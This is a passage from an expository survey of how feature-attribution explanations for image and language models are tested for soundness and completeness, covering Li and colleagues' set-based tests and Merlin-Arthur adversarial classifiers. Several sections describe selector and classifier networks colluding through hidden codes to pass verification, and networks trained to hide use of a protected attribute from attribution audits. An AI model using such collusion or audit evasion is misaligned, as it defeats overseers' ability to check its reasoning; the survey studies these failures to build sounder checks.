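To prove this, we multiply every contribution by d × y. The resulting numbers average at least γ and lie between −100 and 100. Because the order is random, a run of L features is a random sample of these numbers, and the average of a large sample is rarely far from the overall average. The probability that a given run averages zero or less is at most e^(−cγ²L), for some constant c. There are at most d² runs, so the probability that any of them fails is at most d² × e^(−cγ²L), which drops below δ when L is large enough.

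The constants can greatly change the required run length. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, gives rough lengths for 50,176 features and δ = 0.05. With the limit of 10/√d on each coordinate, the required run is longer than the whole input, even at the largest possible margin, γ = 1. If no coordinate exceeds 2/√d and γ is 0.5, a run of about 1,800 features is enough.

The proof requires the random order, but the pixels of a photograph are not randomly ordered. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object and favour the same label, so a smooth patch is not a random sample. In the desk photograph, for example, a smooth mask can cover just the computer. The theorem also doesn't deal with nonlinear networks, more than two labels, other infills or an average over many mask sizes. It shows that restricting the choice of masks can produce soundness, but not that the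 total-variation penalty does so for image classifiers.

Even in the linear model, practically every run of the length that ensures soundness justifies the correct label. A method could therefore be both complete and sound by returning any such run without looking at the contributions, but its explanation would not show which features mattered most.

### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated this benchmark by late 2026, so the scores come from a single group and cover only methods from 2022 or earlier. Papers on newer methods mostly report other tests. The main comparison in *Learn to Rank* reports retention, deletion and the accuracy that remains as pixels are removed, but not soundness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) looks for the weakness of retention scores by optimising the retention curve directly and then examining the network's hidden computation, rather than by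 testing soundness.

SEAMS would be especially interesting to test for soundness because it has no total-variation penalty. Trędowicz and colleagues limit the mask's size and randomly crop, rotate and blur the composite image during the search, which should make it harder for a mask to exploit fine details. When they kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their surroundings, a vision transformer gave the label an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method.

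These results concern labels the masks were meant to support. The infill used during the search also comes from distorted and blurred copies of the same photograph, so the infill itself can contain evidence for the label. Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as sufficient only together with this infill. But SEAMS can preserve any output a user chooses, and a small change to its objective would let it search for masks that raise the probability of a wrong label. That experiment would show whether random distortions can replace smoothness as protection against unsound masks.

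## What if soundness means that only predictive features are highlighted?

Proof-style soundness depends on heat maps for labels that the network rejects. The set-based criteria of Li and colleagues instead apply to one heat map for one label. The heat map should highlight all the predictive features and no others. This is closer to what people usually expect of a heat map, but testing it requires a way to find out which features are predictive.

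### Two overlapping sets

Let η(i) be the score that a heat map gives feature i, and φ(i) the amount of predictive information that the feature holds for the network. Neither can be negative. They define two sets:

A = the features with η(i) > 0 (highlighted)

I = the features with φ(i) > 0 (predictive)

The heat map is sound if A lies within I, complete if A contains I, and optimal if the two sets are identical. Few heat maps would meet these conditions exactly, so Li and colleagues also define two ratios:

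soundness = (total η of the features in both A and I) / (total η of the features in A)

completeness = (total φ of the features in both A and I) / (total φ of the features in I)

Here is an invented example with four features:

| Feature | Score η | Information φ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 4 |

The heat map highlights a, b and c, while the predictive features are a, c and d. Soundness is (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.7, and completeness is (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6.

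The two ratios are weighted versions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted features that are predictive, and recall is the share of predictive features that are highlighted. Both count every feature equally, so each is ⅔ in the example. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses this unweighted recall for linear models, where the model's weights show which features matter.

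Other researchers weight their measures by the scores. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes and measures the share of a heat map's total score that falls on the objects needed for the answer. This measure has the same form as soundness. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports the share that falls on pure noise features, which corresponds to 1 minus soundness. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) weights both precision and recall by the scores. Its precision matches soundness, but its recall is stricter than completeness. Completeness counts feature c fully if its score is above zero. In *AttributionLab*'s recall, the highest score is scaled to 1 and c counts for only one sixth, so recall in the example is 0.39.

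All these measures require a list of the relevant features. No such list exists for an ordinary trained network, and Li and colleagues say that knowing φ would require a complete understanding of the network. They therefore use accuracy as a substitute, assuming that of two sets of features, the one on which a network is more accurate holds more predictive information.

### Estimating soundness in batches

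The soundness test uses the original network and a labelled dataset with one heat map per image:

1. Hide every pixel and record the accuracy as 0.
2. In every image, reveal the hidden pixels with the highest scores. The first batch is 2% of the pixels, and each later batch is 1%. Estimate the other pixels from their neighbours, as in ROAD.
3. Measure the accuracy. If it has risen by less than 0.01 since the previous step, mark the new batch as non-predictive in every image, but leave it visible.
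4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracy reaches a chosen level.
5. In each image, divide the total score of the unmarked visible pixels by the total score of all visible pixels. The average over the images is the soundness at that level of accuracy.

The next table uses invented numbers, with a target accuracy of 0.60.

| Batch | Total score | Accuracy afterwards | Rise | Marked non-predictive? |
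|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.300 | 0.300 | no |
| 2 | 6 | 0.305 | 0.005 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.195 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.110 | no |

The visible pixels have a total score of 20, and the marked batch accounts for 6 of it, so soundness is 14 / 20 = 0.70. If another heat map ranked the pixels the same way but gave the marked batch a total of 4, its soundness would be 14 / 18, or about 0.78. Both maps would get the same result on a retention test.

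The fixed threshold can make the result very sensitive to small differences. If accuracy rises by 0.012 with each additional 1% of pixels from one heat map, every batch passes and soundness is 1. If it rises by 0.008 with a second heat map, every batch after the first fails, although the two maps rank pixels almost equally well. With steps of 2%, each batch of the second map would add 0.016 and pass.

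Each verdict also applies to the whole dataset. A batch that corrects the predictions on 40 of 5,000 images raises accuracy by 0.008, so it counts as non-predictive even in those 40. A batch that corrects 60 predictions counts as predictive in all 5,000 images.

Accuracy also depends on the true labels. If the network mistakes a wolf for a dog, revealing the pixels responsible for "dog" does not raise accuracy, so the test counts them as non-predictive. *AGOP-IxG* excludes misclassified inputs from its evaluation for a similar reason, since a model may use different features to reach a wrong answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some tasks. Agreement with the network's prediction on the full image would be a more natural measure for explaining the network's own behaviour.

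### Measuring completeness by deletion

To measure completeness, Li and colleagues hide every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, fill the gaps as before, and record how far accuracy falls. They repeat this for thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.1. Any predictive features that a heat map missed stay visible and can keep accuracy high, so a larger fall indicates a more complete map.

Gupta and colleagues measure proof-style completeness in the opposite way, by keeping the highlighted features and hiding the rest. For the earlier model that outputs 1 if either x₁ or x₂ is 1, a heat map that highlights only x₁ is complete in the proof-style sense but not in the set-based sense.

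However, deletion cannot show how incomplete a map is. In the same model, this map highlights half of the features that matter but scores no better than one that highlights only the unused x₃. In the model that needs both features, it scores as well as a map that highlights both x₁ and x₂.

The test measures a difference in accuracy, so it can rank heat maps by completeness but doesn't give the ratio in the definition. If a map gives every pixel the maximum score, the test hides the whole image and the map does extremely well, so completeness is only informative together with soundness.

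### The size of the scores

Li and colleagues compare two sets of scores for three features, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 1.1, 100]. Both rank the features in the same order, so retention and deletion tests give both the same result. But the first set suggests that all three features matter to a similar degree, and the second that almost all the importance lies with the third.

The soundness ratio reflects this difference. If only the third feature is predictive, soundness is 3 / 6 = 0.50 for the first set and 100 / 102.1 = 0.98 for the second. If only the first two features are predictive, soundness is 0.50 for the first set and 0.02 for the second. The second set's score varies more because nearly all of its attribution is on the third feature.

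Completeness is the same for both sets because its definition depends only on whether a score is above zero. The deletion procedure distinguishes them because it applies thresholds to the scores themselves. Dividing each set by its largest score gives [0.33, 0.67, 1] and [0.01, 0.011, 1]. At a threshold of 0.5, the procedure hides two features under the first set and one under the second. The outcome therefore also depends on the rescaling method. Integrated Gradients, for example, divides the change in output among 50,176 pixels, so its raw scores have no natural relation to a threshold of 0.5.

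To compare value-based with order-based tests, Li and colleagues altered heat maps from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for smooth masks. They produced an "Introduce" version of each map, with higher scores, and a "Remove" version, with lower ones. There were three ways of doing this:

| Scheme | Introduce | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | add 0.6 to every score | subtract 0.6 from every score |
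| Random | add a random amount of up to 0.6 to each score | subtract a random amount of up to 0.6 from each score |
| Partial | raise the lowest 40% of scores to the 80th percentile | set the scores between the 60th and 80th percentiles to 0 |

Each test then produced one curve for the original maps and one for each altered version. The Hausdorff distance between two curves is the greatest distance from any point on either curve to the nearest point on the other. Li and colleagues took the smallest of the three pairwise distances and averaged it over the schemes and attribution methods.

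| Test | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.503 |
| Soundness | 0.183 |
| Deletion | 0.019 |
| ROAD | 0.014 |

Deletion and ROAD barely distinguish the altered maps from the originals, while the two set-based tests clearly do. But sensitivity to a change doesn't prove that a test evaluates it correctly. Adding 0.6 to every score gives each pixel a score of at least 0.6, so the completeness test hides the entire image at every threshold of 0.5 or below, which makes a large distance almost automatic. The distances are also hard to compare with one another because the curves plot different quantities.

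The changes in order are not minimal in every scheme, though Li and colleagues describe them that way. In the partial scheme, the lowest 40% of pixels move above the next 40%. Deletion probably fails to detect even this change because the top 20% of pixels keep their order, and hiding them may already destroy most of the accuracy.

### A model with known answers

Li and colleagues also checked whether their tests give the right answer in a simple case. They drew 1,000 inputs, each with 200 independent, normally distributed features, and labelled each input by the sign of the sum of its features. Their model computes the same sum, so it always predicts the right label. Each feature contributes its own value to the answer when the sum is positive, and minus its value when the sum is negative.

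About half of the contributions on a typical input count against the label. Li and colleagues set these to zero because the tests accept only scores of zero or more. "Predictive" therefore means that a feature supports the label, which is narrower than being used by the model, since this model adds up all 200 features for every input.

They then altered the correct heat maps 1,000 times by adding scores to non-predictive features and 1,000 times by removing scores. As expected from the definition, the correct maps and the maps with scores removed had a soundness of 1, while the maps with added scores had lower soundness.

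The results for completeness are less clear. Li and colleagues predict that adding scores improves completeness and removing them lowers it, but later report the reverse. The later statement is probably a slip, because they also say that soundness ranks the maps in the opposite order. The maps with added scores came last on soundness, so they should come first on completeness, as predicted. But the prediction is itself odd, because by definition only features in both A and I count towards completeness, so highlighting more non-predictive features should not change it. If the measured completeness did rise, the deletion procedure was affected by something other than the ratio it is supposed to measure.

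The linear model is also an easy case because its features are independent and each contributes separately to the sum. The check therefore doesn't show how the tests handle features that duplicate each other or matter only in combination.

### Results on ImageNet

For their main benchmarks, Li and colleagues used VGG16, a standard image classifier, and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. The first benchmark compares Integrated Gradients with three variants that combine its heat maps for 20 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad calculates their variance.

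All three variants improved soundness considerably. Only SmoothGrad improved completeness, and Li and colleagues call those gains very marginal. They argue that gradients fluctuate strongly between almost identical images, so a single map gives high scores to some irrelevant pixels by accident, and combining several maps reduces these errors. The benefit was much less clear in ROAD and deletion tests. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better than SmoothGrad, so the choice of test affects which variant looks worthwhile.

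The second benchmark compares six methods: Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, IBA and InputIBA. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values. IBA restricts the flow of information through a hidden layer to find the parts the network needs to preserve its prediction, and InputIBA extends this method to the input pixels. No method came first on both criteria. Extremal Perturbation did especially well on completeness, while IBA and Grad-CAM were among the best on soundness.

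A smooth mask that extends beyond an object's edges will include most of the predictive pixels and some irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, found this pattern in a hand-programmed network. The network counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour, so the relevant pixels are known exactly. Extremal Perturbation had high recall and low precision on this network, which agrees with the ImageNet results. IBA did well on both measures. Grad-CAM also had high recall, but enlarging its coarse map to the size of the image reduced its precision.

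The same hand-built network also shows that accuracy-based tests can rank attribution methods badly. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they found the relevant pixels, then compared this ranking with those from retention and deletion tests. The rank correlations were 0.42 for retention and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. The set-based tests fill in hidden pixels less disruptively, but they are vulnerable to the same problem because they also rely on a network's accuracy on partly hidden images.

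### Does equal accuracy mean equal information?

Li and colleagues support both procedures with theorems based on the assumption that more accuracy means more information. In symbols, for any two sets of features F₁ and F₂:

if accuracy(F₁) < accuracy(F₂), then information(F₁) < information(F₂)

Here the information in a set is the sum of φ over its features. The completeness theorem follows directly. If the network is less accurate with map 1's features hidden than with map 2's hidden, then less information remains when map 1's are hidden, so map 1's features contained more information.

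The soundness theorem concerns the visible features at a given accuracy. Among all subsets of them with the same accuracy, it selects the one with the lowest total score. According to the theorem, this subset contains exactly the predictive features, so dividing its score by the total visible score gives the soundness. The proof uses a second statement:

if accuracy(F₁) = accuracy(F₂), then information(F₁) = information(F₂)

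This does not follow from Li and colleagues' assumption, although they write that it does. The assumption allows two sets of features to have equal accuracy but different amounts of information. For example, two copies of the same feature hold more information than one if φ is positive for both, even though the second copy leaves accuracy unchanged.

Adding the second statement as an assumption would complete the proof, but hiding any single predictive pixel would then have to change the accuracy. Each pixel belongs to only one image, so hiding it would have to change whether the network classifies that image correctly. In most photographs, hardly any individual pixel has that much influence, so nearly all pixels would count as non-predictive, including most of those in the object itself.

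Because φ cannot be negative, revealing more features can never reduce the total information, so even the original assumption implies that doing so can never reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for fully trained networks. But the label of Kelly and Chockler's photograph changed from "ladybug" to a newt as more pixels became visible, which is a counterexample if "ladybug" is correct.

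### Copies and combinations

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example that exposes two weaknesses of the batch procedure. There are five features, each 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The label is 1 if exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. All eight possible inputs are equally likely.

X₁ is indispensable, but useless alone. X₂ and X₄ are interchangeable, because either one reveals the other, and a classifier needs X₁ together with one of them. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Suppose that a classifier makes the best possible guess from the features it can see, and that a heat map gives X₁, X₂ and X₄ scores of 4, 3 and 2. The map is sound, because it highlights no irrelevant feature. Revealing one feature at a time gives:

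| Feature revealed | Accuracy afterwards | Rise | Marked non-predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | – | – |
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| X₂ | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| X₄ | 1 | 0 | yes |

The procedure credits only X₂, so it calculates a soundness of 3 / 9, or ⅓, instead of 1. X₁ fails because its partner is still hidden, and X₄ fails because its counterpart is already visible. If the heat map had ranked X₂ before X₁, then X₂ would have failed and X₁ would have passed. (The table starts from the accuracy of guessing. The published procedure starts from 0, so with two equally common classes the first batch would pass whatever it contained.)

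Li and colleagues recognise that a feature may contribute more alongside some features than alongside others. To reduce the resulting bias, they reveal pixels in batches and stop before accuracy levels off. Both precautions help in this example. If X₁ and X₂ are revealed together, accuracy rises by 0.5 and both features pass. If the test stops once accuracy reaches 1, it never marks X₄.

Neither precaution is reliable in general. A batch helps only if it includes all the features that work together, and any irrelevant feature in the same batch passes too. Larger batches miss fewer combinations but let more irrelevant features through. If a single batch contained the whole image, every heat map would count as perfectly sound.

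Stopping early doesn't help when the heat map ranks copies near the top, as a good heat map should. In Carter and colleagues' beer review with three sufficient groups of words, revealing the other two groups adds little once the first is visible. A heat map that highlights all three could lose soundness because it includes the other two.

Running the network on the unmarked features alone would catch some of these errors. The theorem requires those features to reach the same accuracy as all the visible ones, but the procedure never checks this. In the example, the only unmarked feature is X₂, whose accuracy alone is 0.5, so the check would show that the procedure had wrongly marked X₁. It would not detect a wrongly marked copy, because the remaining features would still reach the same accuracy.

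More fundamentally, φ assigns each feature its own amount of information and adds these amounts, but predictive power often doesn't work this way. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) show why in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. When a model predicts house prices, longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone but highly predictive with the other features, because together they give the exact location. Distance from the ocean is useful alone but replaceable, because the location already determines it.

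König and colleagues also construct two datasets in which two features each explain half of the variation in the target and together explain all of it. In the first, the features are independent and their contributions add up. In the second, they partly duplicate each other but also interact, and the two effects cancel exactly. Every subset of features therefore has the same predictive power in both datasets. König and colleagues measure the best possible predictor rather than a particular network, but the batch procedure also tries to infer the role of individual features from how well subsets perform. Searching the subsets more thoroughly would not by itself show whether features contribute separately or through a mixture of overlap and interaction.

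## Can an adversary make soundness a guarantee?

Wäldchen and colleagues include an adversary in their explanation method, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, which consists of three programs. Merlin and Morgana both receive the whole input and select features from it. Merlin selects features to make Arthur, the classifier, output the true class, while Morgana selects features to make Arthur output a wrong class. Arthur receives only the selected features, with no indication of which program selected them, and may answer "don't know". The names come from a type of proof studied in complexity theory since the 1980s, in which a verifier checks evidence from a prover it cannot trust.

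If Merlin usually succeeds and Morgana rarely does, Merlin's features must carry information about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit on that information, but it depends on two quantities that are hard to measure.

### From collusion to an adversary

The design grew out of research on rationales, which are short extracts from a text that justify a label. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained one network to select words and another to predict the label from those words alone. High accuracy therefore seemed to show that the selected words were informative. But Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the two networks can learn a shared code, as in the example of the boats and islands.

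Yu and colleagues proposed giving the leftover words to a second classifier, which also tries to predict the label. If the selector picks meaningless words, the informative ones are left over and the second classifier succeeds. Wäldchen and colleagues found a way around this check. In their example of four film reviews, the selector uses the word "The" to signal that the meaning of "good" or "bad" is reversed, and the first classifier labels every review correctly. But each selected phrase occurs in one positive and one negative review. The same is true of each leftover, so the second classifier can only guess.

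Also in 2019, Chang and colleagues introduced an adversarial selector, the forerunner of Morgana. It breaks up the collusion over boats and islands as follows:

1. Merlin and Arthur settle on their code, in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island".
2. Morgana takes a photograph of a boat and shows Arthur the sky. Arthur answers "island".
3. Arthur cannot tell whether Merlin or Morgana selected a piece of sky. To avoid such mistakes, it learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
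4. The code no longer works for Merlin, who has to switch to features that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues observed the difference on photographs of five handwritten digits. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the masks were so small that the visible pixels revealed little about the digit. With Morgana, the error rate rose for small masks, as it should when there is too little evidence to identify the digit.

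Chang and colleagues assume that features are independent, that selectors choose a feature without seeing its context, and that everyone plays perfectly. Wäldchen and colleagues drop all three assumptions and work with error rates measured on test data.

### What the error rates guarantee

There are two classes, and each error rate is the higher of the rates for the two:

ε_c = share of inputs for which Arthur does not give the true class when shown Merlin's features

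ε_s = share of inputs for which Arthur gives the wrong class when shown Morgana's features

Game-based completeness is 1 − ε_c and game-based soundness is 1 − ε_s. The answer "don't know" counts against completeness but not against soundness, so an Arthur that always gives this answer has a soundness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The aim is to show that Merlin's features have high precision. Suppose that Merlin selects some features from an input y. Their precision is the probability that another input has the same class as y, given that it contains the same features:

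precision = P(class of x = class of y | x contains the features selected from y)

The average over all y is Merlin's average precision. The definition does not take into account the fact that Merlin chose the features, so agreeing on a code with Arthur does not raise their precision. Sea, for example, has a precision of only ½, whatever they have agreed.

Precision also limits how much the features reveal about the class:

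average mutual information ≥ H(class) − H_b(average precision)

H(class) is the initial uncertainty about the class, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains if a guess is right with probability p.

For photographs, precision is almost impossible to measure directly, because a set of pixels large enough to reveal the class hardly ever recurs in a second image. The error rates offer a way around this. Take all the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of "boat". At least a share 1 − ε_c of the boat photographs contain one of them. If Morgana plays perfectly, at most a share ε_s of the island photographs do, since Morgana could have used any such feature to fool Arthur. The collection as a whole therefore separates boats from islands. Theorem 2.11 turns this into a statement about Merlin's individual selections:

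average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, describes the dataset, and the relative success rate, α, compares Morgana with Merlin. If both error rates are 0.05 and B, κ and α are all 1, then

average precision ≥ 0.95 − 0.05 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90

The features then carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the class. Larger values of κ/α quickly weaken this guarantee, even though the measured error rates stay the same:

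| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0 |

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues invented a dataset that shows why κ is necessary. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. The second class is the reverse, with six images of a single fruit and one image of all six fish.

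Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so a particular fish gives no information about the class, and the true precision is 0.5.

The fish are spread out in the first class and crowded together in the second. To measure this, consider only the images that contain at least one fish. A given fish appears in one of six such images in the first class and in the only such image in the second. The ratio is 1 / (1/6) = 6. In general, κ is the average of this ratio for the set of features and the class that make it largest, using the worst feature in each image. Here κ is 6, and with α = B = 1 the theorem gives

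average precision ≥ 6/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) ≈ 0.36

This is correct, since the true value is 0.5. Someone who wrongly assumed κ = 1 would calculate 0.71 and conclude that the fish were informative. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both error rates would be 1%, but the precision would still be 0.5.

A second theorem avoids κ by making a claim about only part of the dataset. If Morgana is perfect and Arthur plays as well as possible against it, Merlin's features completely determine the class once the inputs on which Arthur fails are discarded. In the example, the 12 images with a single fish or fruit remain. This holds because if two remaining inputs from different classes shared one of Merlin's features, Morgana could have used it to fool Arthur on one of them, and that input would already have been discarded. On the full dataset, the features may still be worthless.

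Calculating κ for real data would require a search through all possible sets of features. κ cannot exceed the number of features in a single input, but this limit is too high to be useful. If the features are square cut-outs of a fixed size, an image has roughly as many features as pixels. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, κ = 784 makes the guaranteed precision negative when the error rates are 0.05. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit is 2^784.

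### How good does Morgana have to be?

A low ε_s can mean that Arthur is hard to fool or that Morgana is bad at fooling it. The relative success rate α corrects for the second possibility. It is computed only on inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of some class. α is Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the other class, divided by Merlin's success rate on those from the class itself. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, α is 0.1, and a measured soundness error of 0.05 is treated as 0.5.

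Morgana only needs to find ways to fool Arthur that use the same features as Merlin, and to find them about as often as Merlin uses those features. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that this is realistic if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. For tables with few columns, Morgana can try every combination of features. Each person in the census data they use has 14 attributes, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven.

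But the two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In another of their examples, every image in the first class has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each image in the second class contains the same k pixels as one of these images, hidden among many others. Merlin shows all k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for the second, and Arthur checks the sum and the count. Arthur is always right. To fool it, Morgana would have to find k pixels with the sum s among all the others. This is a version of the subset sum problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Soundness therefore looks excellent, although the k pixels occur equally often in both classes.

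### Is collusion hard to find?

Even if a dataset has a large κ, Merlin and Arthur still have to find a way to exploit it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies how hard this is for a pair that deliberately tries to achieve high completeness and soundness with uninformative features.

The proof translates a known hard problem into this task. The problem is to choose k points in a network with as many links between them as possible. Each point becomes an input outside the class, and each link becomes two inputs inside it. Merlin can justify these two inputs with an informative feature, found only in them, or with an uninformative one that also occurs in the two outside inputs at the ends of the link. Every uninformative feature that Arthur accepts exposes those two outside inputs to Morgana. If soundness allows at most k exposed inputs, the colluders should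 choose the k points with the most links between them.

Solving the task exactly is therefore NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive strategy, where m is the number of possible features. With a hundred million features, this factor is about 10.

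Wäldchen warns that the result does not rule out deception. It concerns the worst case, and neural networks classify well even though classification is also NP-hard in the worst case. Colluders also don't need to come close to the most deceptive strategy, since a moderately deceptive one would already make the measured error rates misleading. A more practical obstacle to deception is that Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy from training data but must also use it on test data, where an intricate code based on quirks of the training images would probably fail.

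### Hiding discrimination by sex

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game could expose a classifier designed to mislead. They used census records, trained Arthur to accept men and reject women, and allowed Merlin to show one attribute per person. They also penalised Merlin for showing "sex", as a company might to hide discrimination. They removed marital status and family relationship from the main experiment because both strongly indicate a person's sex.

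| Soundness required? | Penalty for showing "sex" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| no | none | Merlin showed "sex", and Arthur discriminated successfully |
| no | 3.5 | Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated |
| yes, at least 90% | 3.5 | Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty |
| yes, at least 90% | 10 | Merlin hid "sex", and completeness fell to 45% |

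In the second row, the choice between showing education and showing working hours encodes the person's sex. Morgana could break this code by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education. Once soundness was required, the classifier could no longer discriminate covertly.

For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task and penalised them for high attribution scores on "sex". With each of the six attribution methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, the network predicted sex with about 98% accuracy while the method gave the attribute little weight. A network without access to "sex" reached only 75%, so the manipulated networks were clearly using it.

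When marital status and relationship were put back into the data, the game no longer stopped the discrimination. With the penalty of 10 and soundness required, Merlin mostly showed "relationship", and completeness reached 71%. This agrees with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. Someone inspecting the explanations would see which attribute Merlin relied on, but would have to recognise it as a stand-in for sex.

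Wäldchen and colleagues say a hiring audit could work the same way. The company would supply Arthur and Merlin, and the auditor would bring a separate Morgana to test soundness, then check the features Merlin selects for protected attributes. The auditor's Morgana would need to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin, which may be difficult if the company has much more computing power.

They checked the theorem on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 and 4 or 6 and 9. These images are simple enough that small sets of pixels recur, so precision can be estimated. One set of pixels from a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. Assuming that κ and α are small constants, they calculated a bound that was always below the measured precision. The bound was close for large masks but much too low for small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to stop identifying one of the two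 digits.

This supports the assumption only for an easy task. If almost every selected set of pixels identifies the digit, precision is close to 1 and the bound holds even if the dataset has a large κ that Merlin never exploited. The same check is impossible on photographs of everyday objects, where the assumption is more doubtful, because the features don't recur.

### From pixels to concepts

Training three competing programs on large images is also difficult. Turan's 2023 doctoral plan, *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, notes that the tests had so far covered only basic datasets and lists unstable training as a main obstacle. It proposes moving the game from pixels to more abstract features.

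Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) carry this out in *Neural Concept Verifier*. A frozen network first scores each photograph on a fixed list of concepts, for example by how well the image matches certain words. Merlin and Morgana then select 32 concepts per photograph instead of pixels, and Arthur classifies the image from these. For CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the concepts describe objects, and Arthur sees 12 concepts.

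| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet: accuracy (%) | Game on pixels: completeness / soundness (%) | Game on concepts: completeness / soundness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 |

The game works much better on real photographs after this change. On CIFAR-100, completeness rises from 15.3% to 83.3%, slightly above the accuracy of an ordinary network. The gain is similar on COCOLogic, whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in a photograph. On ImageNet, the concept version is still 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. Soundness means little by itself, since the pixel version scored 96.3% on it for CIFAR-100 while failing to classify most images.

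High scores on both measures can still give a weak guarantee when there are many classes. The theorem covers two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to one class against all the others. The guaranteed precision can then never exceed the completeness for that class, which averages 0.67 on ImageNet. But a feature unrelated to the class has a precision of about 0.998, because two random images almost always both fall outside the class. A bound of 0.67 is therefore worthless, even with κ = α = 1. Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and do not calculate the bound in their experiments, and they state that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data".

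Concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but they add a step that the game does not check. If the frozen network wrongly detects a handle in a photograph of a bowl, Merlin can select "handle" and Arthur can accept it. The explanation then accurately describes what Arthur received, even though the photograph shows no handle.

### Language models

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin hides the parts of the document that matter least to the correct answer, and Morgana hides the parts whose absence is most likely to produce a wrong one. Both choose what to hide by masking one word or sentence at a time and recording how Arthur's probabilities change. Arthur learns to answer from the original document and Merlin's version, and to either abstain or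 answer correctly on Morgana's.

In tests with three small models on three sets of questions, this training reduced wrong answers on Morgana's documents by 2 to 50 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, at about the same accuracy on the original documents. It also didn't require people to label unanswerable examples, because Morgana creates them.

Parcalabescu reports a test on German planning law in a later company post, also called *Bounding Hallucinations*. The models had to decide whether the case file for a hydrogen pipeline showed that a legal condition was met. The file did not settle 22 of the 100 questions. A model trained with the game recognised 20 of these, the same model without this training recognised 11, and the best of four leading commercial models recognised 16. The test is small, each model answered only once, and a more cautious model has an advantage on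 questions the file does not settle. But the model trained with the game gave 5 wrong verdicts in total, compared with 15 for the commercial model with the highest overall accuracy.

These results show that the game is useful for training, but the information guarantee is less secure. Deiseroth and colleagues use a simplified bound that omits κ and α. With completeness and soundness of 90%, this bound guarantees a precision of at least 0.80 and at least 0.28 bits of information. If κ/α were 5, the same completeness and soundness would guarantee less than 0.01 bits.

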